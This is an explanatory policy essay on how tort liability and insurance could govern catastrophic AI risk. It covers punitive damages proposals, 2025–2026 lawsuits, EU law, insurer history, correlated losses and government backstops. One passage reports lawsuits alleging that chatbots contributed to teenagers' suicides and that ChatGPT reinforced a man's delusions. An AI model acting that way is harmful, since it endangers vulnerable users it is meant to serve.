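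Some precedent is more favorable to Weil's proposal. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, and three of the justices who voted to uphold the award considered the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But that potential harm would have fallen largely on the plaintiff. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Nearly all of a $10 billion award under Weil's proposal would reflect danger to such people, which may be a worse problem than the ratio of punitive damages to actual loss.

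Weil does not expect judges to adopt his rule on their own. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, argued years ago that punitive damages should make up for harms that escape compensation, and the courts did not follow them. Weil would rather have a legislature act. It could drop the recklessness requirement, and a clear statute would warn companies in advance, which might answer part of the Supreme Court's concern. He told Filan that legislatures almost never make suing easier, but he hopes that a government alarmed enough to consider banning large models would see liability as the milder choice.

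Causation is hard to prove even for ordinary damages. A plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's conduct and that it was a foreseeable kind of result. After an attack with a biological weapon, the developer could argue that the attacker would have found the same help in a textbook or a rival's model. Courts also differ in how broadly they define what was foreseeable. It is foreseeable that a badly controlled model might hurt someone, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted exactly how. Weil thinks judges should use the broad definition, but concedes that no single change in the law would make them do so.

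In almost every state, wrongful death law compensates relatives for their own losses but not for what life was worth to the person who died. Weil observes that, on a literal reading of this rule, quick and painless human extinction would produce zero damages. He doubts that any court would go that far, but the rule would still understate the harm from a disaster that mainly kills people, and he would change it by statute.

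Misuse gives courts a further reason to hesitate over strict liability. Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet and empties it. He expects virtually every court to refuse to hold the developer strictly liable, and he seems right. A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. But courts have generally declined to apply strict liability to people who sell dangerous things, including guns, rather than use them. The current *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, also excludes activities in common use from its category of abnormally dangerous activities, so the case for strict liability may weaken as more companies build powerful models. Weil says that advanced AI already fits the category, although he admits that judges are unlikely to agree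 unless somebody first persuades them that the risk is real.

The developer of an open-weight model, which anybody can download and alter, cannot withdraw it after the first accident. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would make the developer strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by its released model or by altered versions of it. Weil agrees that Meta might have to pay if terrorists built a weapon with a modified version of one of its models. But he sees no way to hold Meta liable if Chinese companies learned from the model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's product then caused the harm. He therefore thinks open release may need direct regulation.

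Lawsuits take years, and a catastrophe might come before the first judgment. Weil answers that the expectation of liability changes behaviour, so a statute could work before anyone sues. If everyone took enough care, no developer would pay a punitive award. To deal with developers who underestimate the danger, he would also require insurance coverage that increases with a model's abilities.

Ramakrishnan also worries that liability could discourage developers from investigating their own models for dangers, because a plaintiff can later read the resulting documents to a jury. The public depends on developers to find those dangers. Weil's rule partly allows for this, because it measures N by what the developer knew or reasonably should have known, so deliberate ignorance is no defence. But the plaintiff has to convince a jury that a test nobody ran would have found something. Ramakrishnan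 concludes that liability needs to work alongside regulators or neutral experts with the power to check what developers are investigating.

### Who is liable at the end of 2026

No American court or legislature has adopted Weil's plan. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. A state could also apply product liability, under which a seller pays for injuries from defective goods, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Product liability is also less strict than it sounds, because to show that a design was defective, a plaintiff usually has to point to a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the injury, so the court weighs costs and precautions much as it would under negligence.

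Most of the early lawsuits concern chatbots and vulnerable people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go forward. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, another teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Seven more suits against the company followed on one day that November, and another in December alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of a man who killed his mother. These cases test whether a developer must pay for the harm its model does to one person or one family, and OpenAI could pay any likely award. They provide little evidence of how a court would treat a catastrophe with thousands of victims and several possible causes.

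California has gone furthest by statute. One law bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. Another lets some people injured by companion chatbots sue. The transparency laws in California and New York do not make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Several bills would go further. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would create a federal right to sue developers on product liability principles. Bills in Michigan and Florida would let families sue over harm to children from companion chatbots.

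The Future of Life Institute's model bill is the closest to the first part of Weil's plan. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would be strictly liable for an event, or a series of events within a year, that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims could recover the full amount from any frontier developer that helped build the model, and the developer could not shift the cost to its business customers by contract. The bill's thresholds would exempt most useful products from strict liability, which answers much of Ramakrishnan's complaint, but they would also exclude near misses such as Weil's drug trial. None of the bill's key provisions requires a developer to hold more money, so it would help victims of a $5 billion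 disaster considerably more than victims of a $1 trillion one.

Scholars are still divided over what should replace or supplement negligence. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different rules for different kinds of AI harm. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance much more expensive. His view may carry particular weight because he leads the drafting of principles on AI liability for the American Law Institute, which also publishes the *Restatement*.

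The European Union has changed its law more than the United States has. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software and AI systems as products. Courts may presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the victim. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) treats the reform as an admission that people injured by AI have trouble getting evidence. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the EU never adopted it.

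Liability under the revised directive requires a defect but not proof of carelessness. A developer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for AI, because a new model may fail in a way that no existing test would have revealed. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

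## How insurers set and enforce safety requirements

Liability insurers make 90% of all payments to tort victims, according to an estimate Trout cites. An insurer that expects to pay for its customers' accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it can turn away a customer who won't cooperate. Supporters of private governance hope that AI insurers will use this power much as a regulator would.

Safety requirements set by insurers depend on liability, because a developer that owes nothing for a harm has little reason to insure against it. In 2025 a California working group suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) objected that insurance probably won't work without liability.

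### From application to claim

A furniture maker that wants fire insurance first fills in a questionnaire about its wiring, solvents and past fires. The insurer may send an engineer to check the answers. It can then refuse cover or offer it on conditions, such as a working sprinkler system, at a premium that depends on what the engineer found. The policy usually has a deductible, the part of each loss that the furniture maker must cover. The insurer may inspect again during the year, and it can raise the premium at renewal if the sprinklers have rusted.

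After a fire, an adjuster investigates the claim. If the owner lied about the sprinklers, the insurer can cancel the policy retroactively and pay nothing. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue explain in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that this saves money because the insurer can take most applications on trust and closely examine only the few customers who make a claim. This is sensible for ordinary fires but a poor check against a catastrophe, because the insurer discovers the lie after the harm.

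Suppose a factory is worth $10 million and has a 1% chance of burning down each year. Sprinklers would cost $30,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.4%, lowering the expected annual loss from $100,000 to $40,000. An uninsured owner who knows these numbers will install them, but a fully insured owner paying a flat premium will not, because the insurer gets the $60,000 saving. This problem is called moral hazard. With a $1 million deductible, the owner would get only $6,000 of the saving, which is still less than the sprinklers cost. The insurer can give the owner enough reason to install them by offering a $60,000 premium discount or by refusing to insure factories without sprinklers.

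Monitoring can also help. Trout describes a study of American drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than other drivers, and became 30% safer once the monitoring began.

### How fire insurers came to write the codes

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, takes Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia as its model. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the AI insurer that employs Trout. The fire insurer that Franklin helped start in 1752 inspected houses and charged more for dangerous ones. In 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front, because the trees got in firefighters' way. Three years later a rival opened to insure those houses, so owners could keep their trees if they paid for the extra risk.

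Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, spent heavily on protecting his cotton mill from fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused because it charged well-protected and poorly protected mills the same rate. In 1835 Allen and other mill owners founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It inspected members' mills and turned away careless owners, and the members kept the money saved by having fewer fires.

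Sprinklers spread later in the century, but installers disagreed about how to fit them. In 1895, installers within a hundred miles of Boston used nine standards for pipes and spacing. Insurers and sprinkler makers met to settle on one, and in 1896 fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, which still writes model codes. After a fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in 1904, insurers began inspecting cities' water supplies and fire brigades as well as individual buildings, and in 1905 their national board published a model building code.

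The codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Governments nearly always do, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why. Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices accordingly, so residents of a town with lax enforcement pay more for insurance.

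Fire insurers had advantages that AI insurers lack. Fires were common enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked, inspectors could see when a sprinkler was missing, and engineers could burn test walls repeatedly. Public fire brigades and legally binding codes also helped reduce fire losses.

### Regulators or damage control?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers could regulate safety better than government in several fields. An insurer collects information from thousands of claims and loses money when it misjudges a risk, while an agency does not pay for the accidents it fails to prevent. Insurers can also let customers pay a higher premium instead of taking a precaution. The owner of an old building where sprinklers would be unusually expensive could choose to do so, whereas a legal mandate would usually require every owner to install them.

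Insurers sometimes pay for safety that no single customer would buy. Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, also protects cars without one, because thieves can't tell which cars have it. Car owners therefore buy fewer transmitters than would be best for everyone. Insurers benefit from the general fall in thefts, so they often give a 20% discount to owners who buy one. Since 1959, American car insurers have also funded an institute whose crash-test ratings push manufacturers towards safer designs.

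The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical. The furniture factory's discount only restores the sprinklers that an uninsured owner would have bought anyway. They call this damage control, because the insurer has only undone a harm that its own policy would have caused. They also think competition often discourages prevention, because if one insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival can offer that factory a cheaper policy the next year. But they accept that insurers who specialise in one industry can reduce losses.

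The evidence on whether insurance reduces harm is mixed. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite signs that workplaces became safer when insurers tied premiums to each employer's injury record, especially at large firms. But researchers have also found strong moral hazard in car insurance, and insurers who cover discrimination claims have mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued. The pollution studies that Trout reviews are more relevant to catastrophes. Insurance against routine pollution sometimes made it worse, while insurance against oil spills and storage tank leaks seems to have reduced both. However, insurers can learn what makes a tank leak from the hundreds of thousands of underground tanks in the United States, and they cannot learn about AI catastrophes that way.

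### The cyber insurance record

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could revise their requirements every year, while a single regulation might take many years. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the insurance did little to improve security.

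Insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers did not employ the experts needed to find such gaps, and brokers pressed for light assessments. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, much as Allen's insurer had treated cotton mills, so a company that improved its security could expect to pay about the same as before.

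Past claims were a poor guide to future losses for cyber insurers because hackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, insurers faced a surge of claims over ransomware, which criminals use to lock a company's files and demand payment. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that insurers had not foreseen the surge and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers also lost some of the best evidence about which defences had failed, because the lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes kept it out of records that a plaintiff might obtain. In 2022 Congress passed a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff think Congress could have done this twenty years earlier if officials had not waited for insurers to collect the data.

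Trout views the same history more favourably. Two large attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion, yet claims against American cyber insurers were only 32.4% of premiums that year. He attributes the later surge in claims largely to the pandemic, when offices moved hurriedly to remote work. But an insurer can set the right average price without knowing which customers are careless, so healthy profits do not refute Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint.

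The spread of multi-factor authentication is better evidence in the insurers' favor. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* attributes it partly to insurers' nervousness about cyber risk. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks multi-factor authentication without calculating what the precaution is worth. Trout expects AI insurers to set similar conditions. He adds that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and type of business, could discourage firms from releasing AI too widely, although such premiums would not reward careful firms.

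### Trout's test

According to Trout's December 2025 article, insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's loss prevention outweighs the moral hazard its cover creates. Trout's employer has a stake in whether insurance reduces harm, though it did not fund the research.

If uninsured firms already took the right amount of care, insurance could not improve on it, so Trout begins by looking for what makes them careless. Suppose the furniture maker wrongly believes that the chance of fire is 0.3% and that sprinklers would cut it to 0.1%. Sprinklers then seem to be worth only $20,000 a year, and the uninsured owner does not install them. An insurer's $60,000 discount would correct the mistake, so the owner would take more care with insurance than without it. This is Trout's answer to the charge of damage control. But the same owner expects to lose at most $30,000 a year to fire and won't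 willingly pay a premium of $40,000 or more, so a legislature may have to make insurance compulsory.

In frontier AI, Trout finds a race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that rivals can copy for free. He sees the most room for improvement in preventing rare, large accidents that injure people who aren't customers, because unhappy customers already punish many smaller failures.

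Whether insurers would do this safety work depends on the market and the law. Trout expects more effort from an insurer with a few very large policies than from one with many small ones, and still more from specialists and mutuals. An insurer without competitors also keeps more of the benefit of its own safety research. Insurers can save money by preventing accidents or by helping customers win lawsuits, and vague legal rules make the second option more attractive. Under negligence law, a single dominant insurer might even prefer low safety standards across the industry, because courts often judge whether a firm was careless by comparing it with other firms.

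This explains the history well, since Allen's mutual passed nearly every part of the test and the cyber insurers failed much of it. But Trout does not measure either effect, so he identifies where insurance is likely to help without showing that it would help enough. He also accepts that insurers struggle with deliberate misuse, and writes that they "will never replace the police". This is a serious limit because one of the main fears is that somebody will use a model to make a weapon.

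He does not expect the AI market to pass his test on its own. For catastrophic AI risks, he thinks insurers would refuse cover, weaken it with exclusions or charge annual premiums of more than 10% of the policy's limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. He would require the few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and encourage them to form a mutual insurer that could borrow their engineers. Developers might resist, because they would have to open unreleased models to a company that their closest rivals partly own, whereas mill owners revealed little by showing an inspector their sprinklers.

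### AI cover in 2026

Most business policies written before the AI boom did not mention AI, so insurers might have had to pay for AI accidents under them. The industry calls this "silent" cover, and insurers are now removing it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability insurance, the basic cover many businesses buy. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Roughly 82% of American property and casualty policies are based on the office's forms, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

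In April, The Information reported that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, and CSIS counts over 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to reject claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unproven allegation could be enough to lose cover. AIG has secured the option to exclude AI damage but says it has no current plans to use it.

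AI developers can buy only modest cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. For other businesses, specialist insurers sell policies with limits of $25 million (Armilla) and $50 million (AIUC).

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. Three people separately judged whether each product covered each threat, excluded it, left it unclear or had no public position on it. They sorted the threats into four groups:

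- Some insurers openly cover the threat, such as a model whose accuracy declines over time.
- Older policies may cover it by accident.
- Insurers are actively excluding it.
- It does not fit conventional private insurance, as when a failure in one widely used model hits thousands of companies at once.

As Leung and colleagues acknowledge, their study probably overstates how much cover exists. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, but the policy itself may contain exceptions.

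Specialist insurers check different things before they sell a policy. Munich Re, which has offered AI cover since 2018, agrees with the customer on a target accuracy or error rate and pays if the system misses it. It evaluated an AI tool that screens mortgages before insuring it. Beazley asks applicants how they govern their AI. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT, whose training and testing they cannot show to an insurer. AIUC audits customers against its own standard, AIUC-1.

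Munich Re's method is the closest to the old fire inspections, because it tests the product and estimates how often it will fail. That works for a mortgage tool, which has a narrow job and countable mistakes, but nobody can set an agreed error rate for helping terrorists. Beazley's questions could have the same problems as the cyber questionnaires unless somebody checks the answers. Insurers also cannot examine the most dangerous models when developers restrict access to them. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

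### What exclusion does for safety

CSIS describes the insurers as regulating by withdrawal and worries mainly that businesses will adopt AI more slowly. Exclusion helps safety in one way, by removing moral hazard. A bank that loses its cover for AI mistakes must pay for them itself, so it may test its chatbot more thoroughly or keep it away from important decisions.

For that to work, the bank has to know that its cover is gone and be able to pay. Fenwick warns that insurers often narrow policies by changing definitions, which a customer may notice only when it makes a claim. Small firms may go bankrupt before paying their victims, who then have no insurer to pay them either. A blanket exclusion also treats careful and careless firms alike, so no firm can get cover by improving. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI site, instead urges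 insurers to require good risk management in return for cover. That would be better than withdrawing cover, but the post takes cyber insurance as its model, and Schwarcz and Wolff's findings suggest that insurers would have to inspect far more than cyber insurers did.

Most of the pressure also falls on firms that use AI models rather than on the developers who could fix them. A hospital that loses its cover can use a model less but cannot repair it. OpenAI's standard contract caps its liability to a business customer at the last twelve months of fees, except for intellectual property claims, and other developers offer similar terms. The exclusions of 2026 therefore probably make some well-informed businesses more cautious, but they mostly leave firms uninsured.

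Frontier AI developers have little insurance cover for a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, insurance companies that a firm owns and funds to cover its own losses. Unless a captive passes some of the risk to outside insurers, no outsider has to approve the developer's precautions before the developer gets cover.

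## Catastrophic losses that insurers cannot price

A developer would find few insurers willing to cover it against a catastrophe. In *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982), Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out nine criteria that insurers use as a standard test of whether they can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI.

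| Criterion | What an insurer wants | What the association found |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Hard to judge unless somebody has validated the system |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could pay for the worst case | Faulty code or a failure in health care or finance could cause very large losses |
| Average loss | The typical claim is moderate | Fines and misinformation could make claims unusually large |
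| Loss frequency | Enough claims to learn from | Little data now, probably enough in a few years |
| Information asymmetry | The customer knows little that the insurer does not | Insurers struggle to verify how customers manage the risk |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers the cost and customers can afford it | Uncertainty may make cover too expensive for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Customers accept the most that the insurer will pay | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
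| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Cover for harmful or biased content may meet objections |
| Legality | The law is clear and permits the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

The association gave each criterion one of three marks. The worst mark means that the risk violates the rules of traditional insurance, and it appears only in the first five rows, which determine whether an actuary can calculate a price. In its shorter summary, the Geneva Association (2025) singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS repeats this list in one passage but replaces average loss with loss frequency in another.

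The association admits that its scoring is subjective. It also considered only the risks that businesses face from generative AI, such as a chatbot that gives customers false information. An engineered pandemic would presumably score worse.

CSIS quotes Abraham and Sharkey's view that the industry's worries about insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is growing, as it did for cyber risk. They are probably right about routine claims. Insurers could use data on a thousand chatbot errors to price similar claims, but that data would be little help in pricing a disaster that hits every customer at once.

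### When every policy fails together

Suppose an insurer sells a thousand policies of $100 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in a year. The insurer should expect ten claims, or $1 billion. Some years will be worse. If the customers' losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of claims usually strays from ten, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.15 claims

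To survive a year three standard deviations worse than average, the insurer needs money for another 9.4 claims, or about $0.9 billion.

Now suppose that all thousand customers rely on the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing each year. The expected loss is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 billion in a year when the model fails. It therefore needs $99 billion in capital on top of the expected loss. The investors who provide that capital want a return, assumed here to be 8% a year.

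| | Independent losses | Simultaneous losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Extra capital | $0.9 billion | $99 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $75 million | $7.9 billion |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $1.08 million | $8.9 million |

The higher premium is almost 9% of the cover. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a similar rate, about 6% to 10%, for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover.

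The example is extreme, because customers use different models and one fault would rarely ruin every customer. But if only a tenth of the policies depended on the failed model, the insurer would still owe $10 billion at once. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, normally absorb such losses by spreading them around the world. They held a record $790 billion at the start of 2026, according to figures from the broker Aon reported in the newsletter Connected. A $1 trillion disaster would exceed that total, which also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

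Leung and colleagues studied 55 AI threats and consider dependence on a few models the only truly new insurance problem among them. A fault in one of these models could cause many losses at once, as a hurricane does. Insurers can identify a hurricane, measure its wind speed and limit how many houses they cover on one coast. But a model fault has no path to track and no agreed scale of severity, and insurers often do not know which models their customers use. Leung and colleagues found no product that publicly offered to cover such a failure across many customers.

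### Heavy tails and unknown odds

No adult is ten times as tall as another, so the average height of a hundred people is a good guide to the next hundred. Losses from earthquakes and wars are different, because one event can cost more than all the earlier ones combined. Statisticians say that such losses have a heavy tail, and often describe them with a Pareto distribution. If every accident costs at least $1 million, the chance that one costs more than x million dollars is

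P(loss > x) = 1 ÷ x^α

The number α determines how quickly large losses become rare. When α is 1, a loss ten times as large is one-tenth as likely. The table shows how much an insurer should expect to pay per accident under two policy limits.

| α | How much rarer a loss ten times larger is | $1 billion limit | $1 trillion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32 times | $2.9 million | $3.0 million |
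| 1.0 | 10 times | $7.9 million | $14.8 million |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | $62 million | $2.0 billion |

Without a policy limit, the expected loss would be infinite whenever α is 1 or less. The average of past claims would never settle, because an accident would eventually be large enough to raise it again. A limit makes the price finite, but the developer, the victims or the state must bear any losses above it.

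Even with the $1 trillion limit, the price depends on α, and the expected payment ranges from $3 million to $2 billion. An actuary needs records of large accidents to estimate α, and AI has had too few such accidents.

Insurers may also misjudge how often accidents happen. If the thousand policies each had a 1.5% chance of loss instead of 1%, each would cost the insurer $500,000 more than expected, on average. Selling more policies would not help, because the same mistake would affect all of them. Competition makes such mistakes worse, since the insurer that most underestimates a risk tends to quote the lowest price and win the customer, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Trout suggests that insurers protect themselves by charging extra when they are unsure of the odds.

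### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens to a cost-benefit analysis of climate change when the heavy tail of possible outcomes includes the ruin of society. He first noted that people who estimate the spread of outcomes from a few observations must allow for the true spread being wider than those observations suggest. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a heavy tail, even if the underlying risk does not have one.

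A simplified version shows why he called his result dismal. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster. If it happens, there is a 1/2 chance that it halves everyone's consumption once, a 1/4 chance that it halves consumption twice, a 1/8 chance that it does so three times, and so on without end. Suppose also that an extra meal becomes twice as valuable each time consumption halves. The expected value of having stored one extra meal is then

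(1/1,000,000) × (2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + …)

Every term inside the second bracket equals 1, so the sum is infinite. Apparently, people today should give up almost everything to store a little food, even though the disaster is very unlikely. If each further halving were a quarter as likely as the one before, the sum would be finite.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result depends on letting the value of an extra meal rise without limit. The same reasoning would implausibly justify spending nearly all of society's income on preventing asteroid strikes. If an extra meal in the example could never be worth more than 1,024 times its present value, the answer would fall from infinity to eleven millionths of a meal. Robert Pindyck showed that with such a ceiling, a heavy tail does not always justify more spending than a thin one. He added that society faces several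 possible catastrophes and cannot spend most of its income on each.

Weitzman accepted that some ceiling must exist but thought nobody knew where to put it. This part of his argument survives the criticism. It shows that how much society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe can depend mostly on assumptions about the worst cases, for which no data exist. It does not show that society should pay any price. A government deciding whether to permit the activity cannot avoid relying on such assumptions, whereas an insurer with a $2 billion policy limit can, because it never has to value losses above $2 billion.

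### What happened with reactors, bombs and viruses

In the 1950s, American insurers would offer nuclear power companies no more than $60 million of liability cover. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst reactor accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress responded the same year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of federal cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the federal money with contributions from the industry itself.

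With terrorism, by contrast, private insurers offered cover before governments backed it. British insurers sold it until Irish republican bombs wrecked parts of the City of London in 1992 and 1993 and reinsurers withdrew. The insurers then set up a mutual, Pool Re, with Treasury backing. American insurers had mostly included terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge. After the attacks of September 2001 cost them more than $30 billion, many stopped offering the cover, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002.

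| | First losses | Next losses | Largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear accidents | $500 million of private insurance for each site | Up to about $166 million for every reactor in the country, nearly $16 billion in all | No fixed sum: liability ends and Congress decides what else to do |
| British terrorism | A set share from each insurer | Pool Re's fund of more than £6 billion and over £2 billion of private reinsurance, as of the early 2020s | Unlimited Treasury loans, which Pool Re must repay |
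| US terrorism | An insurer's deductible: 20% of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance covered | Above the deductible, 20% from the insurer and 80% from the Treasury | No further payment once total losses pass $100 billion in a year |

If an American insurer with $1 billion in such premiums faced $700 million of claims after a large attack, it would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The Treasury would pay the other $400 million.

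The nuclear case is the best evidence that private insurers can handle a potentially catastrophic technology. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer of cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each premium based on what it finds. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer.

But insurers have priced only that first layer. In 2016 the Japanese government put the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion (almost $190 billion at the time), including about $70 billion of compensation. The American scheme would have paid out at most a little over $16 billion. Every American reactor also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut it down. The favourite precedent for regulation by insurers therefore depends on the kind of central authority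 that critics of AI licensing want to avoid.

Life insurers have long records of deaths, including those from the 1918 influenza, and they paid claims during Covid-19 without a crisis. Losses from business closures were harder to insure. An American insurers' association estimated in 2020 that small firms were losing between $255 billion and $431 billion a month, while the country's property and casualty insurers had only about $800 billion to pay every kind of claim. Most of these insurers had excluded viruses from their policies. Congress lent small firms about $800 billion through one programme and later forgave most of the loans.

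Trout concludes that insurers price "known unknowns" fairly well but that unknown unknowns ruin them. He counts nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths among the successes, and terrorism and business closures among the failures. He adds that governments did not foresee the September 2001 attacks or the long lockdowns either. This explanation fits terrorism better than pandemics. American insurers began adding virus exclusions in 2006, after the SARS outbreak, so many had recognised the danger and declined to cover it. When Munich Re and the broker Marsh launched a pandemic policy for businesses in 2018, they found almost no buyers before Covid-19.

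### A compulsory policy for a few developers

A law could create the missing demand, but Trout warns that a badly designed one would achieve little. If Congress required thousands of AI companies to buy $100 million of general cover, insurers would compete for the business and learn the right price only as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, and the richest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own).

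His alternative is the narrow requirement that frontier developers carry about $2 billion in insurance coverage. Insurers could not exclude the main dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and the collapse of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Any insurer would need a rating of at least A from AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' ability to pay claims, and might also have to search systematically for new threats.

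Trout expects almost no insurer to voluntarily offer more than $500 million of cover. The government would therefore threaten to make insurers sell the cover together through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge high premiums. Developers could avoid that by founding a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to its members. Either body would probably be the only seller, which would give it power over developers.

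A mutual of frontier developers would spread risk poorly. Shipowners' mutuals cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, so thousands of ships share the cost of a wreck. If five AI developers shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million. That would give them good reason to watch one another, but five members are too few to make losses predictable.

The policy limit also weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. If the 1-in-10,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm from the earlier example is a yearly risk, society's expected loss is $100 million a year. The insurer's is only $200,000, because it would pay no more than $2 billion. A 1-in-200 yearly chance of a $2 billion accident has an expected cost to the insurer of $10 million a year, fifty times as much, so a sensible insurer would have its engineers work on preventing that accident first.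 Safeguards against the smaller accident may also prevent the larger one, but the insurer has little reason to check whether they do.

Trout's partial answer is that the premium would be large enough to make a developer notice a danger its founders might prefer to ignore. At 6% to 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. But to reward safeguards as well, the insurer would have to know which ones work.

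### A backstop in stages

CSIS accepts that private insurers cannot cover the largest correlated losses, and recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop but not activate it yet. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, and state insurance commissioners would identify which losses businesses can no longer insure. Congress could then decide how much federal coverage to add, if any.

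CSIS describes a scheme in which private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay the next few tens of billions, and federal money would come only after that. The sums come from GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers, brokers and researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The report suggests that by 2030 insurers could offer cover in the billions for ordinary failures of AI agents. For biological weapons, infrastructure collapse and loss of control, it considers a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

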